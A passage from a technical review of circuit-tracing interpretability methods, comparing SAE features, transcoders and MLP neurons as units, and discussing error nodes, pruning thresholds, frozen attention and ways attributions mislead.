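An edge between SAE features on either side of an MLP is harder to interpret, because it runs through the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues write the edge as

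z · ∂z′/∂z = z · ( ∂z′/∂y · ∂y/∂z ),

where z is the earlier feature's activation, z′ the later one's, and y the MLP output. The last factor changes with the input, because each neuron's slope depends on everything else that the MLP is reading.

A feature with the same activation on two prompts can activate a later feature on one and suppress it on the other, even when only a single gated neuron connects them. Suppose the earlier feature raises only the neuron's gate value, by 1 for each unit of its own activation, and the later feature reads the neuron's output with a weight of 1. If the gate value is large, the slope between the two features is close to the neuron's up value. The slope is therefore about 3 on a prompt where the up value is 3, and about −3 on a prompt where other parts of the model push the up value to −3. In Llama 3 8B, the full edge is a sum of such terms over 14,336 neurons.

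Between transcoder features, the direct connection is a fixed number, the dot product of the source's decoder and the target's encoder. For two features at the same token, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply it by the source's activation:

A(s→t) = z_s · ( dec_s · enc_t ).

If the dot product is 0.5, a source activation of 4 adds 2 to the target, and a source activation of 1 adds 0.5. The formula leaves out the target's bias and holds only when the target is active, since its ReLU would otherwise set it to zero.

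A fixed weight also lets researchers study connections without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder of one transcoder feature in GPT-2 Small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish and other European surnames.

If the source is at an earlier token, its contribution must pass through attention. An attention head multiplies the vector at the earlier position by a fixed matrix W_OV and scales the result by the attention weight between the two positions. Each path through a head therefore has a fixed weight, dec_s · (W_OVᵀ enc_t). The path's contribution is this weight times the source's activation and the attention weight, both of which depend on the prompt. The total edge is the sum of the contributions from all such paths.

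Neurons fall between SAE features and transcoder features in this respect. Under RelP, the direct edge from a source neuron with output direction d_s to a gated target neuron at the same token is, apart from the normalisation factor,

A(s→t) = h_s · ½s_t · ( u_t (w_gate · d_s) + g_t (w_up · d_s) ).

The two dot products give each pair of neurons two fixed weights instead of one. How these weights combine depends on the target's gate and up values on the prompt, so the edge can change sign from one prompt to another. Unlike an edge between SAE features, it doesn't involve thousands of other neurons.

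### The local replacement model and its error nodes

A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers, so its edges add up the contributions of several decoders. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a feature s that reads at layer ℓ_s to a feature t that reads at layer ℓ_t as

A(s→t) = z_s · Σ dec_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) enc_t, summed over the layers ℓ from ℓ_s up to ℓ_t − 1.

The matrix J describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and the source's position reaches the target. It sums over every route through attention heads and the residual stream, with attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen and all MLPs blocked, so the edges are direct effects. For example, a feature at layer 3 with an activation of 5 might write to layers 3, 4 and 5. If its decoders for those layers contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of activation to a feature at layer 6, the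 edge between the two features is 5 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 3. A feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, the value before its threshold applies.

These edges belong to a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs. Without correction, this model often fails to match the original model's output, because the errors of each layer carry over into the next. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer test model reproduced the original's top prediction on only half of the test prompts. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original run, and at every layer and position it adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

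With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output in different steps. Each correction is a constant copied from the original run, so it appears in the graph as an error node with no incoming edges.

Error nodes sometimes hide all of the computation that researchers want to trace. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

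### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune them according to their influence on the output, including indirect influence. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² gives the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum has a closed form:

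B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose an output receives 0.75 of its input from node X and 0.25 from node Y, and X receives half of its input from Y. The influence of Y is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, more than twice the weight of its direct edge. Because the method uses absolute values, two inputs that cancel each other out both look influential.

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. With each lower threshold, the graph accounted for less of the important nodes' input, and the share fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58.

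Later work has mostly kept this procedure, using the open-source library Circuit-Tracer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 80% and 98% on Gemma 3, with at most 7,500 feature nodes. It reports that one graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on an H100 data-centre processor. In their study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues use a simpler rule for neurons, keeping each one whose attribution is at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.

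### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

Because attention is frozen, neither neuron graphs nor feature graphs can explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it.

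The same gap appears when the model has to choose 1776, 1945 or 1865 as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention when they perturb features to test their graphs, so those tests can't reveal what the graphs miss. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, has the same limitation. Arora and colleagues instead run their ablations on the original model, where attention can respond.

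An attention score is hard to explain because it depends on two positions at once. Researchers can divide it among pairs of features, one from each position, but a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs per head. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through such interactions and add the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a small number of interpretable components in the space where a head compares positions, and describes the tools for explaining attention as still lacking.

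Another approach is to train the model further so that each head attends to fewer positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this. In one graph, five connections between positions carried 80% of the attribution along the edges from features for "large" to the output "small". The researchers could then trace which features had produced each connection. A similar analysis of the original model took more computation and gave a much more complicated circuit.

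## How attributions mislead when the unit is wrong

An attribution pairs a unit with a number. Attribution formulas produce the number but not the unit's meaning. Researchers work out the meaning separately, usually by reading texts that activate the unit strongly, and then combine it with the number into an explanation such as "the model used the concept of Texas". This explanation can be false even when the number is correct, as the Dallas examples below illustrate with invented numbers.

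### The wrong label

Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 40 on legal text but only about 4 on the names of places in Texas. On the Dallas prompt its activation is 4, and the slope of the "Austin" logit with respect to that activation is 1.5, so its attribution is 4 × 1.5 = 6. A researcher finds that the twenty texts that activate the neuron most are all passages from contracts and court rulings, and labels it "legal". The graph now seems to show that legal concepts help the model name the capital of Texas. The label is wrong, but the score of 6 is right, and ablating the neuron might well lower the logit by about 6.

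This mistake affects learned features as well as polysemantic neurons. In a graph for a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They grouped it with the Michael Jordan features because of its role on that prompt, which they could not have identified from its strongest examples alone.

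They also mislabelled features themselves. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, but they first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. The feature would respond to 36 + 59 under either description, but to 32 + 53 only under the mistaken one.

The classic evidence for this failure concerns Google's 2018 language model BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual "neurons" in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a convincing pattern.

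Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a unit or were randomly sampled. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so similar, even if the direction has no meaning. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. The size of the highest activations differs too. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the ten highest activations didn't overlap.

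These results are weaker evidence about MLP neurons than the word "neuron" suggests, because the units were coordinates of the vector that BERT computes for a special token at the start of each sentence, not activations inside an MLP. Randomly chosen directions in the same space did just as well, with patterns in 82% of the sets. That is a reason to distrust short lists of top examples for any kind of unit, including learned features, but it doesn't show that neurons are worse than the alternatives.

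In later work on actual MLP neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations were not as easy to interpret as the features' weaker ones. A label based on a neuron's top examples may therefore describe those examples well and still be wrong for a prompt that only weakly activates the neuron.

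### Contributions that cancel

Suppose four neurons together represent Texas, and they contribute +5, −4, +3 and −3 to the logit for "Austin". Two of them lower the logit because each neuron's output direction also serves other concepts. The net contribution of Texas is +1, but a graph that keeps only some of the neurons can make it look very different.

| Neurons kept | Apparent contribution of Texas |
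|---|---|
| All four | +1 |
| The highest score | +5 |
| The two highest scores | +8 |
| The two largest, ignoring sign | +1 |
| The three largest, ignoring sign | +4 or −2, depending on how the tie is broken |

In one case, keeping two neurons gives the right total by luck. Adding a third makes the estimate worse and can even make Texas seem to count against "Austin".

Conservation doesn't help once a researcher has dropped some of the units. Arora and colleagues build their subject-verb circuits from the neurons with the highest attributions, considering each neuron separately. The pruning rule of Ameisen and colleagues uses absolute values, which can overstate the influence of neurons that cancel each other. If a fifth neuron contributes an unopposed +2, the absolute values add up to 17, of which the four Texas neurons account for 15. They appear to have 88% of the influence, although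 their combined effect is half that of the fifth neuron.

Neurons are the most prone to this failure, since a gated neuron can have a large positive or negative activation and a concept may involve many neurons. A dictionary with a single feature for Texas would avoid it at this step. But features can oppose one another too, because the weight between two features can be negative. With a cross-layer transcoder, a feature's contributions at different layers may partly cancel within one edge, so that contributions of 2 and −1.5 look the same as a single contribution of 0.5.

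Some cancellations are real parts of the computation. One group of units may promote an answer while another suppresses it, in which case the net figure of 1 is the misleading one. The scores don't distinguish this from accidental overlap.

### One concept in several features

A larger dictionary often uses several features for a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose a graph has five nodes with 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the influence on the output, and the 20% node is a feature for Texas. A rule that keeps the most influential nodes up to a total of 80% retains the first three, including Texas.

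Now suppose a larger dictionary has one feature for Texas in geography and another for Texas in politics, each with 10% of the influence. The order becomes 35, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 5%. The first three nodes make up 75%, and adding either Texas feature would exceed 80%, so the rule drops both. The graph keeps the node with 15% but loses Texas, even though the two Texas features together have 20%.

Feature splitting is easy to find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature responded to only some of the prompts. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder would therefore reduce splitting, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

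In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this split a serious problem, because both features are easy to recognise and the finer division is sometimes more useful.

Neurons don't split in this sense, since the analyst doesn't choose how many there are. But a concept that many neurons share can be pruned in the same way, because each neuron's attribution can fall below the threshold.

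### A general feature with holes in it

Chanin and colleagues worry more about a related failure they call feature absorption. In another SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to detect words starting with "S". It is active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short". A different feature, 1085, responds to "short" in its various forms.

On the word "short", feature 1085 replaces feature 6510 as the main source of the "starts with S" direction. It points only about a fifth as much in that direction as feature 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of feature 1085's direction before ablating it.

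This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and the rest of what the model represents about "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 that points midway between them produces the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

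Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. They trained an SAE with four features on four concepts, whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped responding when both were present. Superposition wasn't the cause, because the SAE had enough features and the directions didn't overlap.

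Absorption could change the apparent mechanism in the Dallas graph. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for Texas cities that does not activate on "Dallas", because a Dallas feature includes the Texas direction in its decoder. The graph would then run from "Dallas" to "Austin" without a Texas node, as if the model had memorised the answer. The graph for a less common city might show two steps, but that difference would come from the dictionary, not the model.

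Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and the rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The test also covers only first letters, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another position.

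Absorption has been studied in SAEs, but transcoders also have a sparsity penalty, and Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the limitations of their method. A neuron may also be silent on some examples of a concept, but not because leaving them out reduces a sparsity penalty, since neurons have none.

### A cause with no name

Suppose the feature for Texas receives a total input of 10 on the Dallas prompt, with 2 from a feature for "capital" and 8 from an error node at "Dallas". Both numbers are correct, but only the edge from "capital" is labelled, so the graph makes it look as if "capital" activates Texas. The real source is inside the error node, where the trace ends, and may be the model's knowledge about Dallas.

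This failure affects SAEs and both kinds of transcoder, but not neurons. Even if a researcher drops the weaker neurons, the remainder is a sum of known neurons that anyone can examine.

The part that a transcoder fails to reconstruct can be large. The biggest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

An SAE's reconstruction error would matter less for explanations if it were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much structure the error has, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors and tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation with linear regression. The regression explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15% to 72% of the variation in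 the whole error vector.

The SAE reconstruction error is too predictable to be noise. Engels and colleagues take the results to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain large groups of directions. Some of the error probably consists of concepts that the dictionary has no feature for yet, and a larger dictionary could reduce that part.

The part that regression couldn't predict seems different. New SAEs trained on it gave worse reconstructions and features that were harder to interpret. It still worsened next-token predictions in proportion to its size. In the middle layers, its size stayed about constant as the SAEs grew wider, provided that the number of active features was fixed. If this pattern continues in larger SAEs, which Engels and colleagues assume but can't show, widening them will never remove this part.

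Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A larger dictionary may therefore shrink the error nodes in a graph but still leave the tokens where they were largest poorly explained. These measurements are for SAEs. A transcoder's error may contain different things, because it also includes failures to imitate the MLP's computation.

### What the checks can and cannot catch

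Ablation is the most direct check on cancellation. If a researcher ablates all four Texas neurons together, the logit for "Austin" falls by about 1, whatever their separate scores. Running the circuit alone can also reveal cancellation. If these four neurons were the only ones that mattered and the circuit kept only the two with scores of +5 and +3, its faithfulness would be 8 instead of 1. But faithfulness is usually averaged over many prompts, and a circuit that overshoots on some and undershoots on others can still have a good average.

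Ablation shows whether an error node matters, but not what it contains. When a concept is split across several features, ablating one of them can understate the concept's importance. For example, removing one of two Texas features may change little because the other remains.

As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that is easy to describe isn't necessarily one the network uses. Ablation can test whether the network uses a unit, but not whether the unit's label is right, because ablating the "legal" neuron has the same effect whatever the neuron is called. Steering, which sets a unit to a chosen value, tests the label more directly. If increasing the neuron's activation on unrelated prompts makes the model write about Texas, the label "legal" is at best incomplete. Steering shows what the neuron promotes, but not everything it responds to.

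Steering results can look more precise than they are. On the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final digit 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit fitted the labels, since 9+9 ends in 8. When they reversed the sign of the features for the digit 9, the corresponding answer would have been 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

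They also acknowledge that such experiments confirm direct edges almost automatically, because with attention frozen, the edge and the intervention both measure the same linear effect of one feature's decoders on the next feature's encoder. The real test is whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. To get a clear change, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, and they usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. A successful experiment therefore supports the direction of an effect much more than its size.

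The best protection against a wrong label is to read texts that activate the unit weakly as well as those that activate it strongly. The most relevant texts activate the unit about as much as the prompt does, and they should come from several sources, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. For the invented neuron, reading texts with activations near 4 would have revealed the Texas place names.

A sample of texts can't rule out that a unit has further meanings unless it covers every case, as when Ameisen and colleagues tested addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Samples of active texts also can't reveal absorption. Feature 6510 tracks words that start with "S" but doesn't activate on "short", so "short" never appears in a sample of its active texts. To find this gap, Chanin and colleagues had to know which words start with "S" and check where the feature was silent.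 Researchers can do this only if they already suspect the right concept.

Grouping related units before pruning deals with splitting and some cancellations. The two Texas features would together have 20% of the influence and stay in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues group features into "supernodes" by hand, but typically on a graph they have already pruned, so the grouping can't bring back anything that pruning removed. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

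The groups also depend on the researcher's judgement. Someone who expects to find a Texas step may build one from features that have little else in common. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to affect later nodes in the same direction, which at least keeps opposing contributions visible.

A researcher can also trace the same prompt with a different kind of unit, or with a dictionary trained from another random seed. If only one of the two graphs has a Texas step, absorption or splitting may be the reason. Switching to neurons can also extend a trace beyond an error node.

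Agreement between two graphs is weaker evidence than it seems, because two dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty may absorb the same concepts and have large errors on the same words. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that recur across seeds are mainly those that match single neurons. A feature that does not recur could be an artefact of training or one of several valid ways to divide up the same computation.

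## How many units a circuit needs

One practical objection to neurons is that a circuit built from them is too large to read. Researchers can make any circuit smaller by leaving units out, so circuits should be compared by how many units they need to account for the behaviour. Circuit tracers use two scores to judge that.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be a measure of the output, averaged over test prompts, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. Write m(M) for its value in the full model and m(∅) for its value after ablating every unit that could have been in the circuit. Then m(C) is the value after ablating everything except the circuit C, and m(M∖C) is the value after ablating only the circuit. The scores are

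faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

completeness = ( m(M∖C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) ).

Suppose the correct verb form leads by 5 logits in the full model and by 1 when every unit is ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.2, its faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8. If ablating the circuit leaves a lead of 1.4, its completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low score means the circuit leaves little out.

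A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If a model has two separate groups of neurons that can each produce the right verb, a circuit with only the first group has a faithfulness of 1. But ablating that group changes nothing, because the second still works, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, which is a bad score.

The baseline m(∅) affects what the scores mean. If a researcher ablates only MLP neurons, attention still runs, and the baseline includes whatever it contributes without them. A faithfulness of 1 then means that the circuit restores everything the MLPs added, not that it contains the whole mechanism. Similarly, if the averages used for mean ablation come from the task's own prompts, the ablated model still receives the information those prompts share, such as that a verb should come next, so the circuit only has to supply what differs between prompts.

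### The result that counted against neurons

The best-known comparison of circuit sizes comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers, on four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with its subject:

- "The parents", followed by "are"
- "The athlete that the managers", followed by "like"
- "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does"
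- "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have".

"Sparse Feature Circuits" trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the vectors. It scored each feature with integrated gradients and kept those above a threshold, varying the threshold to get circuits of different sizes. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas the same procedure needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Eliminating the behaviour required removing only a few feature nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons.

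However, the 1,500 units were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, which are the three kinds of vector that the SAEs reconstruct. None of these has a privileged basis. Marks and colleagues call these coordinates neurons because, as a footnote explains, they define a neuron as any direction aligned with a coordinate axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The experiment shows that SAE features make smaller circuits than such coordinates do, but it did not test MLP neurons.

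The count for features includes error nodes. Each error node is a vector of several hundred numbers but counts as one node, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a comparison with neurons unfair. They therefore also tested feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

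The average over the four sentence types also hides some harder cases. For the type with "does", Marks and colleagues drew a graph small enough to label by hand, but its 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Counting MLP neurons instead

Arora and colleagues repeated the test with the MLP activations included. They kept the same four sentence types and built on the same code, but used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each type, they computed attributions on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They built the circuit from the units with the highest attributions, then measured its faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs, using mean ablation. The features came from Llama Scope, an open collection of SAEs for this model. They used the SAEs whose dictionaries are eight times as wide as the activation vectors.

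The first comparison used integrated gradients (IG), as in the earlier study. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores. Both units describe the same layers, and the output coordinates are a linear transformation of the neuron activations.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a single neuron produces the whole effect and its output direction is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output. If every coordinate contributes equally to the correct verb, keeping 80% of the effect takes 3,277 coordinates but only one neuron.

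Arora and colleagues found that attribution scores varied more for MLP neurons than for the other kinds of coordinate and included more outliers, so a few neurons could account for more of the total. The highest-scoring neurons were spread fairly evenly over the model's layers, while the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

With IG, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAEs. The model has about 2.3 million neuron activations on the five-word prompt "The secretaries near the cars", so a circuit of 200 contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

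| Unit | With IG | With RelP |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output coordinates | Circuits about 100 times larger than with MLP neurons | More faithful than with IG |
| MLP neurons | Circuits somewhat larger than with SAE features | About 200 neurons give nearly perfect scores, level with SAE features |
| SAE features of MLP outputs | Smaller circuits than with MLP neurons | Slightly better than with IG |

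The 100-fold reduction came entirely from the change of vector, because the attribution method stayed the same. Arora and colleagues say that RelP closes the remaining gap, but their text doesn't give a factor for it. Although that gap was much smaller than the first, a researcher who switched to MLP neurons and kept using IG would still have concluded that SAE features give smaller circuits.

RelP also helped the features less than the neurons. It slightly improved circuits of MLP output features but not of residual stream features. The tie is therefore specific to the units and attribution method used, and a method that scores features more accurately could put features ahead again.

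The circuits also have a plausible structure. Arora and colleagues inspected a 500-node circuit for sentences starting like "The secretaries near the cars". The important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were generally in the middle layers and encoded whether the noun was singular or plural. Those at "cars", the last word before the verb, were in very late layers and encoded the verb's number. Marks and colleagues had found a similar division in Pythia-70M, where some features detected the subject's number and later ones promoted the matching verb form.

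### Unpaired prompts, other models and edges

Matched pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" make attribution easier, because subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what is unrelated to grammatical number. Ordinary text rarely comes in such pairs, so Arora and colleagues also computed scores from the original prompts alone. In this test, MLP neurons gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, including SAE features, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG. The ranking stayed the same when they evaluated the circuits with zero ablation. The test shows that the method can work without pairs, but the prompts still came from the same four templates, so it doesn't establish that the method works on ordinary text.

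Arora and colleagues also repeated the paired test on two Gemma 2 models, using SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Circuits of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates on the 2B model, and they were also much smaller on the 9B model. They describe the neurons as "competitive" with the SAEs and as approaching their performance. On the 2B model, SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features gave circuits of similar size. The replication therefore supports the advantage of neurons over MLP outputs more strongly than it supports an exact tie between neurons and SAEs.

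A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. In their edge test, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between 1,000 neurons. They call this 10% of the candidate edges, but they also give up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it at least 20%. The 20% figure fits the set-up, because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs and influence can run in only one direction within each pair.

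At 20%, the average neuron has about 100 incoming edges, which is too many to follow by eye. All the methods in this test used MLP neurons, so it compared ways of scoring edges rather than kinds of unit. It doesn't show whether SAE features would need more or fewer edges.

### From equally sparse to equally good

These results remove one argument against using neurons, at least on this task. The experiments did not vary several factors that affect whether neurons are as good as features for circuit tracing in general.

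Subject-verb agreement probably suits neuron circuits, because it matters in a large share of English sentences and the model only has to choose between two verb forms. If important concepts get priority in language models, as they did in the toy models of superposition, grammatical number is a good candidate for dedicated neurons, while a rarer concept, such as a particular city, may be spread over many. The 40 test pairs for each template have the same form as the training pairs, so good scores don't show that a circuit would work for sentences with a different structure.

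The result also depends on which SAEs the neurons are compared with. The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B used one set, at a single width, and a better-trained dictionary might need fewer features. However, the counting method favours the SAEs. Neurons matched them without error nodes, which Arora and colleagues, following the earlier study, allowed in feature circuits. In this model, an error node for one layer at one token is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

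The subject-verb comparison includes no transcoders of either kind, even though Anthropic's researchers chose cross-layer transcoders partly for their shorter circuits. Arora and colleagues reproduce one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons, but on a different model, so the sizes of the two circuits can't be compared directly. A matched test would trace the same prompts in the same model with both neurons and cross-layer transcoders, then compare the smallest circuits that reach a given faithfulness.

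Two circuits with 200 nodes each may also take very different amounts of work to understand, because a node that responds to one concept needs a single label, while a polysemantic node must be reinterpreted for each prompt. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically.

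### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make circuits small by changing the model instead of the unit of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

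Each neuron in a weight-sparse model reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates become privileged too, since rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero. Gao and colleagues therefore use single neurons, attention channels and residual stream coordinates as nodes, and treat each nonzero weight as a possible edge.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) measures circuit size on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the paper trains an on-off switch for every node to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Nodes that are switched off are fixed at their mean activation (mean ablation). The circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training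 loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues checked that ablating the circuits severely damaged performance. They also used one circuit to predict a failure. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score because the prediction was about the unpruned model's behavior on new inputs.

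A researcher who replicated the work in 2026 found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and easy to interpret but still misrepresent the model. The replication used models trained on simple stories and three language tasks. On two of the tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, as expected, but on the third only some of them did. The circuits looked interpretable but failed several further checks.

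One check used a task that the model had no reason to have learned, which was to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the assigned word more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently build a mechanism from available parts, even if the model never uses them together in that way.

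Some nodes also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was removed. One was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the original. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names, so the even average carried the right information. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the original model finds the name.

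The clearest failure was on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every sentence used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second. The original model was 81% accurate on sentences with two men or two women, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that reached the required loss, but many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender.

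Normalisation explains part of this. Suppose the residual stream at the last layer has a length of 100, of which 10 points towards the correct word. Dividing by the length gives a signal of 0.1. A circuit might supply only 2 of that 10, but if pruning also shrinks the stream to a length of 10, the signal becomes 0.2. The circuit then seems to do more than the whole model, although it supplies only a fifth of the original contribution. Keeping the original denominators during pruning made the circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on the new sentences in one model but made it worse in another.

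These experiments mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used but may have made them less faithful. They cast doubt on the pruning method more than on weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual weights left in weight-sparse models can be interpreted, far more than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and say that full confidence would require stricter tests. Their approach is also impractical as a replacement for circuit tracing in existing models, because weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

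The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues are probably less prone to this problem. They rank neurons by attribution and keep the highest, whereas pruning searches directly for any combination that gives the right answer. Mean ablation also leaves an average signal in the residual stream, which should limit the shrinking. But their faithfulness score still comes from ablating millions of activations at once, and the resulting errors can cancel. If one neuron outside the circuit contributes +3 and another −3, ablating both leaves the output unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

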